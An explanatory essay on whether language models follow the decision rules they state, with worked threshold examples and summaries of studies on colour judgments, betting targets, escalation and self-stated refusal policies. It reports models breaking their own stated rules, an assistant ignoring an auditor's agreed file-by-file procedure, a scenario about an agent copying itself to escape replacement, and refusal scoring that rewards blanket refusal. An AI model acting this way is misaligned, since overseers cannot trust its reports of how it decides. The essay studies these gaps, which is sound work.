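# Do language models act on the decision rules they report?

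## What it means for a model to follow its own rule

A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that answers requests in ordinary language. Companies use these models to sort, to advise and increasingly to make decisions, and a model will usually state a rule when someone asks how it decides. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model states that it refers an application to a human officer whenever it is less than 80% sure of the right decision. The bank then gives it a hundred applications, each in a new conversation that does not include the stated rule. For each one, the model reports how sure it is and either decides or refers the application. The bank can then check whether those hundred outcomes fit the rule.

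A model's stated rule is the rule it gives when asked how it decides or would decide. Its observed rule is the rule that best fits the decisions it actually makes. Both may contain a threshold, the value of some quantity (here the model's reported confidence) at which the decision should change. Suppose the stated rule is to refer every application on which the model is less than 80% sure and decide the rest, but the model refers only those on which it is less than 60% sure. The stated threshold is 80%, the observed threshold is 60%, and the model breaks its stated rule on every application in between. Faithfulness to a stated rule is the degree to which later decisions match what the rule implies, whether or not the rule is a good one. If 25 of the hundred applications fell between 60% and 80%, the model followed its stated rule on the other 75.

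An observed rule only summarises a model's behaviour, and the network need not contain anything that corresponds to it. The rule also depends on which candidates the researcher tried. For example, suppose a model refers all large loans, regardless of its confidence. A researcher who fits only confidence thresholds will see a model that seems to follow a threshold inconsistently.

The conversations are fresh because a model can easily stay consistent with an earlier answer that is still in its context. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the general principles that models endorse with their choices in concrete scenarios. It warns that when both questions are asked in one chat, the model often keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. A single-chat test therefore measures whether a model can follow a rule it has just read, which is easier than following the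 rule without seeing it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a rule is good depends on its consequences, or on some standard outside the model. A bank that loses a great deal on every bad loan might find 80% far too lax. A model that follows a terrible rule exactly is still fully faithful under the definition used here.

Following one's own rule is different from obeying a rule set by someone else. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty with a single batched command. It broke the auditor's rule rather than its own, because it had agreed to the procedure but never offered it as an account of how it works.

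Models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) defines a faithful chain of thought as a true description of what the model was thinking as it arrived at its answer. The usual test adds a hint to a question and checks whether a model that used the hint mentions it. In that work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced, did so 25% of the time. Chain-of-thought faithfulness concerns the process behind one answer, while a stated rule covers a whole class of decisions, most of which the model has yet to make. A researcher can check the rule against the model's decisions without knowing how it made them.

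What remains is the subject here: whether a model's decisions fit the rule it stated for itself.

The loan model can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the bank's written instructions are to refer an application to a human whenever the model is less than 90% sure of its decision. When asked about its own practice, the model gives a cut-off of 80%, and it then refers exactly those applications on which it is less than 80% sure. It follows its stated rule perfectly but disobeys the bank on every application between 80% and 90%. If the bank's records show that a third of the decisions in that band are wrong, the rule was also a poor one. The model might also explain one refusal by writing that the applicant earned too little, when changing the postcode alone would have turned the refusal into an approval. That explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer, but the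 model still follows its referral rule. A second model might obey the bank by referring everything below 90%, yet be unfaithful to its own stated rule because it reports a cut-off of 80%.

### Why the statement and the behaviour can come apart

A language model's description of how it decides and its actual decision are separate outputs, produced in response to different inputs. Training shapes both, though not necessarily together. Pretraining text is full of descriptions of how prudent lenders and careful doctors work, so a model can state a sensible-sounding lending policy regardless of how it later handles a loan application.

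Developers then adjust the model's conduct. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) points out that the leading methods for this mostly compare two text answers to one short prompt and reinforce the better one. A rater who reads "I refer anything below 80%" can reward the sentence for sounding careful, but the procedure doesn't check whether the model follows this rule in later loan decisions.

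Shin goes further and argues that a gap between promise and action is inevitable when training rewards text without observing behaviour. The argument depends on that condition, and developers also train models on tasks using tools, where the reward can depend on what the model did. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young in effect reply that such training may not close the gap, because it typically aims to improve models' capabilities much more than their behaviour. It is hard to tell from either work how far the inevitability argument applies to current training.

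A described situation also differs from a real one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast asking a model outright whether it would copy itself to escape replacement with the input that an agent (a language model that acts through tools over several steps) would receive in the same situation. The agent gets a stream of office messages, including lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and one cheerful email mentions the replacement. Whoever wrote the question has already picked out the fact that matters. A loan file likewise has no label marking it as a borderline case of the model's referral rule.

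Gu and colleagues offer a related explanation. They suggest that a model given a concrete scenario implicitly selects one of several plausible principles, and that a small change in the scenario can change which one it selects. They did not examine the models' internals, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

A model's decisions may still match the rule it reports. The same network produces both, and it may have learned to describe cautious lending and to lend cautiously from the same text. But training as described does not guarantee a match.

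### Three ways to fail

When the stated threshold is 80% and the observed one is 60%, the mismatch by itself does not reveal what went wrong.

The model consistently applies a cut-off of 60%, even when the applications are reworded or reordered, but it reports a cut-off of 80%. It may be mistaken about its rule and not know it, in the sense that it can't state the rule correctly when asked. A model might also be able to give the right figure but report another, perhaps because raters had favoured the more cautious one. These two cases are hard to tell apart from the outside.

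There may also be no stable rule to know. The cut-off might be 60% under one wording, 85% when the form lists debts before income, and something else when the prompt addresses the model as a senior loan officer. A researcher could still fit a rule to a hundred decisions made under one wording, but it would describe the model's behavior only under that wording. Gu and colleagues found that a minor change of prompt format could often flip a model's choice, which is at least a reason to take this possibility seriously. Self-descriptions can also vary with wording. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that if a model gives conflicting accounts of what it would do when the same situation is described in two ways, some of those accounts must be false.

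A model can also correctly identify what its rule requires but not apply it. For example, when asked what the rule requires for an application on which it is 70% sure, the model answers that the case should go to a human, but when given the same application to process, it decides the case itself.

Telling these cases apart takes more than one comparison. Repeating the decisions under different wordings shows whether there is a steady pattern, and giving the model an explicit threshold shows whether it can apply one. The practical consequences also differ. A bank whose model has a steady but misreported cut-off can work out the real one from its records and ignore the model's self-report. The records are much less useful if the cut-off changes with the layout of the form. If the model only fails to apply a known rule, a line of ordinary software could compare its confidence with the threshold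 and refer cases accordingly.

### Human precedents

Psychologists debated this question about people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments and added several small ones of their own. In one, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

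Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by judging which causes are plausible, not by remembering how they decided. For example, a stocking's knit or sheerness seems a plausible reason to like it, unlike its place on a table. Such reports can be correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Part of the evidence came from observers who had only read a description of an experiment and predicted what would influence people in it. Their predictions closely resembled the participants' reports, including the errors, which suggests that the participants had no private source of information.

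The same applies to the loan model. If it reports 80% and acts on 80%, it may just have given the answer any prudent lender would give, which happened to match its behavior. Some researchers therefore ask a model the same question about AI systems in general and check whether the answer changes.

The 1977 paper has weaknesses, some of which its authors conceded. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the 1977 review of earlier research selective and argued that the 1977 data did not hold up when analyzed for demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest what answer the experimenter expects.

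Another method, policy capturing, is closer to the tests on models because it quantifies both the rule a judge follows and the rule the judge reports. The researcher has a judge rate many constructed cases, estimates statistically how much weight each factor had in the ratings, and compares those weights with the ones the judge reports. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate 128 invented companies described by 11 factors, then asked each to divide 100 points among the factors according to their importance in his judgments. One broker's points came extremely close to the estimated weights, and the other's matched less well.

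However, the result depended on how importance was measured. Slovic measured it first by how far a factor moved the average rating, and then by the share of the variation in ratings that it explained. The close match appeared only on the first measure. On the second, both brokers' stated weights were far off. He took this as a sign that the first measure was better, because experts should have some insight into their own weighting. That reasoning comes close to assuming what the comparison was meant to test. Anyone who scores a model's stated weights has to choose between the same measures.

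Later studies have found that people know their own decision weights better. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives a typical correlation of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights obtained by different methods, such as self-report and actual choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make a hundred choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then report the weights they had used. Stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.57 on average for films and at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. The choosers also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen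 every choice and were paid for accuracy, so plausible guessing cannot fully explain the choosers' accuracy.

Morris and colleagues attribute part of the earlier pessimism to the kind of rule that researchers fitted to people's choices. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but only 40% of the new participants did that. The others took shortcuts, and an analysis that ignores shortcuts can make an accurate report look wrong. These figures are still an imperfect benchmark for the loan model, because the participants described choices they had just made, whereas the model states its rule in advance and, in a fresh conversation, has no earlier choices to draw on.

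Economists draw the line between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what they choose. Gu and colleagues carry the distinction over to models by giving two competing principles probabilities. Let Pr(A) be how often a model picks principle A, say risk neutrality, across rewordings of a general question, and Pr(A | context) how often its choices in concrete scenarios fit that principle. The deviation is

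D = |Pr(A | context) − Pr(A)|.

If the model gives the risk-neutral answer to nine of ten rewordings and four of its ten choices fit that answer, D is 0.5, and the dominant principle has also changed. The formula works only if the general question asks for the model's own rule, and some of their questions don't. One asks whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, and the model must then choose a date while playing a man called Peter. The model can say that people in general put looks first and still choose differently as Peter without contradicting itself.

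Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, drew a similar distinction in 1974. A person's espoused theory is how they say they would act when asked, and their theory-in-use is the one their actions imply. These correspond closely to the stated rule and the observed rule, and Shin presents the broken promises of AI assistants as a machine version of the distinction. Argyris and Schön also held that a person may or may not be aware that the two theories conflict. The unaware person corresponds to a model that does not know its rule, and the aware person to a model that knows its rule but does not apply it.

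## Comparing a stated threshold with later decisions

A threshold is the easiest kind of stated rule to check against behaviour, because the statement and the decisions each yield a number on the same scale. The check compares the stated threshold with the model's switching point, the value at which it takes each of two actions half the time.

### The procedure

The researcher first asks the loan model for its rule several times, in new conversations and in several wordings. One wording might ask how confident the model must be to decide an application alone, and another might ask below what confidence it refers an application to an officer. If the answers cluster around 80%, the stated threshold is about 80%. If they range from 60% to 95%, the model has no single stated threshold, and choosing one for the comparison would be arbitrary.

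Next, the researcher gives the model applications in new conversations, where it cannot see the rule it stated. The researcher chooses some applications for which the model's confidence is well below 80% and others for which it is well above. If its decisions match the rule, this suggests that some stable property of the model shapes both the self-report and the behaviour, which *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes as a common cause.

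Models usually generate answers with some randomness, and two applications at the same confidence differ in other ways, so decisions rarely flip cleanly at one value. The researcher therefore fits a curve to them, usually a logistic one:

P(refer | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(x − s)))

Here x is the model's confidence in percentage points, and P(refer | x) is the probability that it refers an application at that confidence. The switching point s is the confidence at which this probability is one half, since the exponent is zero when x equals s. The slope a measures how sharply behaviour changes around s. The probability of referral falls from 75% to 25% over about 2.2/a points, which is roughly two points for a slope of 1, close to a strict cut-off, and 22 points for a slope of 0.1. If a is near zero, confidence barely affects the decision, and the value the software still prints for s is meaningless.

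A fitted curve can also hide dips in a model's acceptance rate. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offers models money in return for discomforts such as a longer wait for food, and defines a model's price as the offer it accepts with probability one half. Some models tended to turn down offers at the round values of €10, €100 and €1,000. A logistic curve moves in only one direction, so it smooths over these dips, and it helps to plot the raw acceptance rates too.

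### A worked example

Suppose the loan model, with its stated threshold of 80%, receives fifty applications, ten at each of five confidence levels.

| Model's confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications referred, out of 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Decisions that fit "refer below 80%" | 9 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 37 |
| Decisions that fit "refer below 65%" | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 39 |

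The referral rate drops from 70% at 60% confidence to 40% at 70% confidence. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at about 67% confidence, 13 points below the stated threshold. The logistic curve gives nearly the same answer, with s at about 68% and a slope of about 0.11.

Correcting the 13-point gap between the stated threshold and the model's behaviour would barely improve the fit. The stated rule fits 37 of the 50 decisions, and the best single cut-off, anywhere between 60% and 70%, fits 39. The other 11 don't fit because the model decides differently on applications with the same confidence, which no cut-off on confidence could account for. Some other factor, such as the size of the loan, might explain those 11 decisions, but if nothing does, the model is inconsistent.

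A second model refers all 20 applications at 50% and 60% and decides the other 30 itself. Its stated rule, "refer below 80%", fits 40 of its 50 decisions, but a cut-off of 65% fits all 50. This model follows a strict rule and misreports it, yet its agreement score is only slightly higher than the first model's. A faithfulness score should therefore be reported with the switching point, the slope and the score of the best possible cut-off.

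### Checks on the comparison

Repeating one question is not enough to establish a model's stated threshold, because repetition averages out random variation but not the effect of the wording. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for the most a described user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and separately for the price change that would leave the user indifferent between two offers. If the user would pay up to $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the second should need to be $50 cheaper to appeal equally. The two kinds of answer disagreed widely, and averaging over repeated calls did not remove the disagreement. The models were estimating what someone else would pay, so the result applies to numerical answers in general more than to self-reports.

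The model must also be able to perceive the quantity in its rule. This is hard to check for confidence because the reported figure is itself one of the model's outputs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model might not decide by first producing the probability it reports and then applying a rule to it. If the loan model reports 70% but whatever drives its choice is closer to 85%, its decision to handle the application alone is still consistent with an 80% rule. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by stating the quantity in the case, or by using a quantity with a known true value and asking the model to estimate it separately.

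Agreement between a model's stated threshold and its decisions means little unless it is higher than a constant policy would produce. A model that referred every application, whatever its confidence, would still match the rule "refer below 80%" in 30 of the 50 cases above. If confidence had been below 80% in 45 of the 50 cases, that model would have matched the rule 90% of the time. The first model's stated rule fits 37 of its actual decisions, compared with 27 for the rule "never refer", so the stated rule does add something.

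*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives an example of a good score without the right behaviour, though its scores measure agreement with human labels. In its 156 scenarios, an agent can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. A crude keyword rule, written by someone who had seen the scenarios, agreed with the human majority 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of ten models. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

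The wording of the decision matters as well as the wording of the rule. Pochampally put the same 48 scenarios to each model in five equivalent formats. Across formats, the share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented the act as a bet. That could be sensible caution about betting, but a switching point from one format still may not hold in another.

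Finally, the researcher has to estimate sampling noise. With fifty independent decisions, the fitted switching point in the worked example has a standard error of about three percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 74%. The stated threshold of 80% lies outside that interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With ten decisions, the interval would be more than twice as wide and would include 80%. Asking about the same application ten times does not produce ten independent decisions, since any peculiarity of that application could affect every answer.

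Passing all these checks would not show that the stated rule is specific to this model. Showing that still requires the comparison with AI systems in general. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) covers thresholds supplied in the prompt rather than stated by the model, and reports that open models barely follow them even when the prompt gives the probability of being correct.

### A direct test: how red is a red apple?

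Few experiments ask a model for a numerical threshold and then test whether its decisions follow that number. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) ran one in *When to Call an Apple Red*, using models that read images as well as text. They coloured between 0% and 100% of each object's pixels in black-and-white line drawings. Some objects got their usual colour (a red ant), others got an unusual one (a blue strawberry), and plain shapes such as pentagons got arbitrary colours. The researchers asked the models what share of an object's pixels must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour, and also what colour the object in each image was.

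An answer was faithful if the model named the colour when its share was at or above the model's stated threshold, and said "white" when it was below. The researchers also plotted how often a model named the colour against the decision margin (the actual share minus the stated threshold). A perfectly faithful model would jump from 0% to 100% at a margin of zero. The average distance from that step, in percentage points, was as follows.

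| Model | Objects in usual colour | Objects in unusual colour | Plain shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

The paper's best-known figure is that GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. This appears to describe the worst levels of colouring rather than the average. Faithfulness was near 100% when none or all of the object was coloured, and GPT-5-mini's fell to around 40% at its lowest. The table better shows the overall size of the failure.

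Most of the errors came from models naming the colour at levels far below their own thresholds. Unlike the invented loan model, they had switching points far from their stated rules. When only 20% of an object was in its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects. World knowledge seems to be the reason, because every model was less faithful to its stated rule on familiar objects than on shapes. Drawings of objects contain more lines than drawings of shapes, which might have skewed the comparison, but a gap of 5 to 32 points remained after Nemitz and colleagues matched the drawings on this.

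Another finding suggests that part of the problem is how the models interpreted the question. When an object had no colour at all, four of the five models still named its usual colour in 15% to 25% of cases. No threshold on pixels, however low, describes this behaviour. A model that answers "red" for an uncoloured apple may be giving the usual colour of apples rather than the colour in the image.

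To check perception, the researchers separately asked the models what percentage of the pixels had the colour. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini came close to the true values, while GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to overestimate. A model that overestimates would tend to name the colour too early even if it was trying to follow its rule. The check therefore rules out misperception only for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke its rules least, and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is the strongest example of a model that can tell how much colour is present and still contradicts its threshold.

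The stated thresholds were unstable. Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 30% when it was looking at an uncoloured object to over 60% for a fully coloured one, while GPT-5's rose by only about 3 to 5 points over the same range. Rules that models stated before seeing the image did not drift, but the image could hardly have affected them before it appeared. For one apple that was 10% red, Claude Opus 4.6 gave thresholds of 30%, 30%, 75% and 65% under four arrangements of the rule and colour questions. It called the apple red in both arrangements where it gave 30% and white in the other two. Each answer can be scored against the threshold given with it, but none of the four thresholds can be treated as the model's single stated threshold.

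The design departs from the procedure above in two ways. First, the models gave the rule and the colour judgment in the same conversation, which should have made it easier for them to stay consistent. One arrangement asked for the colour first, so the rule justified an earlier judgment instead of predicting a later one. Second, the example prompts asked the model to "derive a rule to determine the color of a given object". A model could reasonably answer with a rule for anyone to use, without claiming to describe its own behaviour.

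Nemitz and colleagues ran the same task on 173 people and asked them at what point they would "personally" call the object that colour. People who stated a threshold before seeing the images gave 60% on average but switched at 33%. Those who stated it afterwards gave 52% and switched at 26%. Around the middle of the range, only about 30% of their answers fitted their stated thresholds. The researchers attribute the gap to people's known tendency to overestimate coloured areas, by 10 to 20% in earlier work, but they did not measure this in their own participants. The paper concludes that people follow their rules, but its claim that they were over 80% faithful uses thresholds fitted to their answers, whereas the models' scores use the thresholds the models stated.

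A better-supported difference is that people, unlike the models, treated apples and pentagons alike. People also chose from three buttons, one of them marked white, while the models' question listed no options. The buttons may have helped people avoid naming an absent colour.

### Targets that models set in betting games

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, ran nearly the same test with a rule about when to stop. Six models started with $100 and played an investment game in which every gamble lost 10% of the stake on average, so the best move was to leave at once. Some prompts told the model to set its own target. A model that follows a target of $150, for example, stops when its balance reaches that threshold. Each round's prompt repeated the target set in the previous round.

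When instructed to set a target, the models raised it during play in about half of the games, from 20% for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 67% for Claude-3.5-Haiku. Without the instruction, the rate was still 11% to 17%, which suggests that the method sometimes counted a passing mention of an amount as a goal. Counting only goals that the models stated outright, the rate was 25% to 37% with the instruction and almost zero without it. With the instruction, bankruptcies also roughly doubled, from about 19% of games to 36%.

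These figures suggest that a model may change its stated stopping rule within a single game, even with the rule in view. They do not measure how often a model kept playing after reaching its original target, because a raise counts whether or not the balance had reached the old target. Openly changing a rule is also different from continuing to state it while ignoring it, although either would mislead a person relying on the first statement. All six models are older, and Lee and colleagues had no fresh-conversation condition.

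### Switching points without a stated rule

Other experiments measure switching points carefully but never ask the models for a threshold, so they supply only the behavioural half of the comparison. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) comes closest to the loan example. Eight models made predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film ratings, then chose whether to implement each prediction or escalate it to a human. The prompt indicated how predictable the case was, for instance by stating that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The models therefore didn't have to judge their own accuracy, which deals with the problem of perceiving the quantity.

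The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, which escalated little. It was 81% for Qwen3.5-397B, 85% for Mistral Small 24B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the line crossed 50% only above 100% accuracy, which is impossible, so the crossing point is hardly a threshold. Several models' escalation rates also rose and fell as accuracy increased, which a straight line can't represent.

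Whether any of these numbers is right depends on the costs of wrong decisions and escalations. If a wrong decision costs four times as much as an escalation, acting at accuracy p costs 4 × (1 − p) on average and escalating costs 1. The two are equal at 75%, so the model should escalate below that. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that telling Qwen3.5-9B this cost ratio raised its share of cost-optimal choices only from 62% to 64%. The share rose to 79% when the model could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the costs alone, and to 87% with more reasoning as well. Because the reasoning setting can change a model's behaviour, a threshold stated with reasoning on should also be tested with reasoning on.

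To estimate the models' own confidence, the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, measured each model's escalation rate, and looked up which accuracy figure had produced the same rate when included. These implied self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97% across models, while true accuracies were 75% to 80%. The method assumes that removing the figure changes only the model's confidence. If that assumption holds, a model could apply its stated threshold exactly and still escalate far too rarely because it overestimates its accuracy.

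A bargaining experiment tests whether switching points change with the payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf (2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*) gave twelve open-weight models a fixed schedule of nine offers between 10 and 50 points, twenty games each. In an altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so a player who cares only about points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above.

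Only one model put its switching point there. Two others moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never developed a threshold. The first model was also the only one trained for reasoning, but a single case can't show that this training was the cause.

The fixed schedule matters because total rejection rates hide these patterns. A model that rejects only the six offers below 40 has the same overall rate as one that rejects two-thirds of offers at random. Random rejection gives a logistic curve with a slope of zero, so there is no switching point to compare with a stated rule.

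Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, design their study around the distinction between sensitivity, the ability to tell a case that calls for action from one that doesn't, and the criterion, how much evidence a model needs before it acts. They start with two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, that are about equally accurate at deciding when to use a tool, at 65% and 64%. Gemma rarely uses the tool even when it should, while Phi uses it most of the time, including when it shouldn't. In their fitted curve, the slope measures sensitivity and the switching point measures the criterion.

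The questions describe simple physical situations, such as someone using a humidifier in a very dry room, and the model answers whether the action is wise. The evidence score is how many steps closer to normal the action brings the room. If the room is two steps too dry and the humidifier adds two steps of moisture, the score is +2. A dehumidifier that removes three steps would score −3, because it would leave the room five steps too dry. A model that answers yes exactly when the score is positive would have its criterion at zero.

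Among 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. The fit could locate the criterion well for 21 models run without extended reasoning, and 18 of them were conservative, needing more evidence than the rule required. But nine of the 21 never reached a yes rate of one half at any score, so their crossing point exists only on the fitted curve. The crossing point also depends partly on the slope, so a model with weak sensitivity can appear to have an extreme criterion because its flat curve reaches one half only far from the threshold. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the criterion's sign and its rank among models.

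Some apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". To detect this, the researchers also asked whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "No" meant the model should act. A model that is reluctant to act stays conservative under both wordings, while a model that favours "No" looks conservative under the first and permissive under the second. Suppose the criterion is +4 in the original wording and −3 in the reversed one. The average, +0.5, estimates the reluctance to act, and half the difference, 3.5, estimates the preference for "No". Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B favoured "No" in this way, and their criteria were near zero after the correction. The other twelve of the sixteen models tested remained conservative. A test of the loan model should also reverse the question, asking on some runs whether the model refers the application and on others whether it keeps the application.

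The criterion was stable within this task, as ranking the models on each half of the questions gave nearly the same order. However, it did not consistently predict how ready the same models were to act on other benchmarks. A threshold measured on loan applications may therefore not predict well how the same model handles toxic comments, so a stated rule needs to be tested on the kind of decision it is about.

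## Refusal rules that models state for themselves

Refusal rules rarely contain a number, so there is usually no switching point to estimate. A model might report, for example, that it refuses all requests for medical advice, or all except general questions. A researcher can instead use the stated rule to predict whether the model will refuse each request, then count how often the prediction is correct.

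The Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit, from April 2026, compared the refusal rules that GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B state for themselves with how they behave. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and several generations have followed them. Other work, such as *SpecEval*, instead compares models' behavior with their developers' published guidelines.

### From five questions to a score

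The audit takes its categories and most of its test prompts from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of potentially unsafe requests. The benchmark's first version has 45 categories, ranging from threats and fraud to legal advice and religious persuasion, with ten prompts each.

In the first phase, each model answers five questions about its own safety policy for each category. It chooses a default (refuse, comply or "it depends"), lists the conditions under which it refuses and those under which it complies, says whether the phrasing of a request changes its response, and completes a sentence that sums up the policy. The prompt includes a warning that the model's actual responses will be compared with its answers. With this wording, the questions are clearly about the model's own rule, whereas in the colour experiment a model could have offered a rule for anyone to use.

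In the second phase, DeepSeek-V3.1 sorts the resulting 180 policies into four types:

- An Absolute rule is to refuse every request in the category, whatever the context or wording.
- A Conditional rule is to refuse by default but comply in certain circumstances, such as when a copyright holder has given permission.
- An Adaptive rule also depends on how the request is framed, for instance as fiction or as academic work.
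- An Opaque rule is too vague to test. This type includes cases where the model declined to describe its policy at all.

The third phase puts the test prompts to the models in fresh conversations, with only a short instruction to be helpful. The audit collected 47,496 responses this way. Besides the benchmark's prompts and rewordings of them, it used XSTest and OR-Bench, two prompt sets made largely of harmless requests that look harmful. The consistency score for a model and a category is

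score = responses that match the rule's prediction / all responses scored.

For threats and intimidation, GPT-4.1 stated an Absolute rule, which predicts refusal every time. It refused 72 of 207 prompts and complied with the other 135, so its score was 72/207, or 0.348. Opaque rules get no score because they make no prediction.

Religious proselytizing has the lowest scores of any category. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would refuse all such requests, but when asked during the audit for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, it wrote an inviting one. It complied with all ten original prompts in this category, as did GPT-4.1, which had stated an Adaptive rule. Llama-3.3-70B claimed absolute refusal and scored 0.014, while o4-mini would not describe its policy. Few people would object to a post in favour of a religion, so the mistake is probably in the stated rule rather than the behaviour.

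### The results

| Model | Consistency score | Score on the 32 categories where all four models stated a testable rule | Fall in refusal rate on reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 0.800 | 19 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 0.566 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 0.299 | 52 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 0.249 | 37 points |

The highest score, 0.800, is o4-mini's, but that model stated no testable rule in 13 of the 45 categories (29%). On hate speech, for example, it only replied that it couldn't share that. The other three models stated a testable rule for every category. If the 13 missing categories count as zeros, o4-mini's score falls to 0.568, barely above GPT-4.1's. But a model that declines to state a rule has not broken one, so 0.800 is a fair score for the 32 categories where o4-mini did state a rule, though it doesn't cover the other 13. The other models'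 scores hardly change when only those 32 categories are counted, which suggests that o4-mini did not gain much by skipping difficult ones.

The 29% may be too low. GPT-4o, as a second judge, sorted the same policies and agreed with DeepSeek-V3.1 on 43 of 45 categories for each of the other three models, but on only 27 of 45 for o4-mini. It labeled 13 of o4-mini's rules Opaque that DeepSeek-V3.1 had labeled Absolute. More than half of o4-mini's categories might have no testable rule if GPT-4o's labels are right.

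The audit presents o4-mini's result as evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, follow their stated rules better but state fewer of them. However, o4-mini is the only one of the four models that the audit classes as a reasoning model, so the result could easily be peculiar to that model.

The models also described their policies differently. All four stated the same type of rule in only five of 45 categories (11%). This slightly overstates their disagreement, because a four-way match was impossible in o4-mini's 13 Opaque categories. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B agreed most, on 71% of categories. However, about 76% of DeepSeek's rules and 80% of Llama's were Absolute, and two models with those proportions would agree on 61% to 66% of categories by chance.

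Of the 14,072 violations, 82% were cases in which a model stated an Absolute rule and then complied with the request. This is the audit's main finding, but the percentage alone doesn't show that models break Absolute rules at a higher rate than other rules, because Absolute rules were by far the most common type for DeepSeek and Llama. If those two models had broken every type of rule at the same rate, about four-fifths of their violations would still have involved Absolute rules.

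### How far the score is a refusal rate

All three testable types of rule predict refusal on the harmful prompts. An Absolute rule does so by definition. The other two do so because the audit assumes that these prompts never meet the conditions of a Conditional rule and never have a framing that an Adaptive rule allows. A model's score on these prompts is therefore the share it refused, and replacing all of Llama's stated rules with GPT-4.1's would not change Llama's score on them.

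A model that refused everything would score 1.0 under any set of testable rules. It would also get the best possible result on the underlying benchmark, according to *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals. *PsychoSafe* also notes that the benchmark's creators recommend adding a test for excessive caution. The audit added two such tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, but neither contributed any violations.

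The absence of violations on harmless prompts is hard to reconcile with the audit's own definitions. An Absolute rule requires refusing every request in a category, and according to the paper, answering a harmless one also breaks the rule. There could be no violations only if models with Absolute rules refused every harmless request in the relevant categories. More likely, the audit did not apply the models' Absolute rules to these prompts. The paper instead presents the lack of violations as confirmation that the violations on harmful prompts are genuine.

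As a result, the audit barely tests the part of a rule that permits something. For example, GPT-4.1 stated that it would explain privacy concepts and security practices but would refuse to help with unauthorised surveillance. Testing that rule requires both kinds of request, because on harmful prompts alone, a model that follows it gets the same score as one that refuses anything mentioning surveillance.

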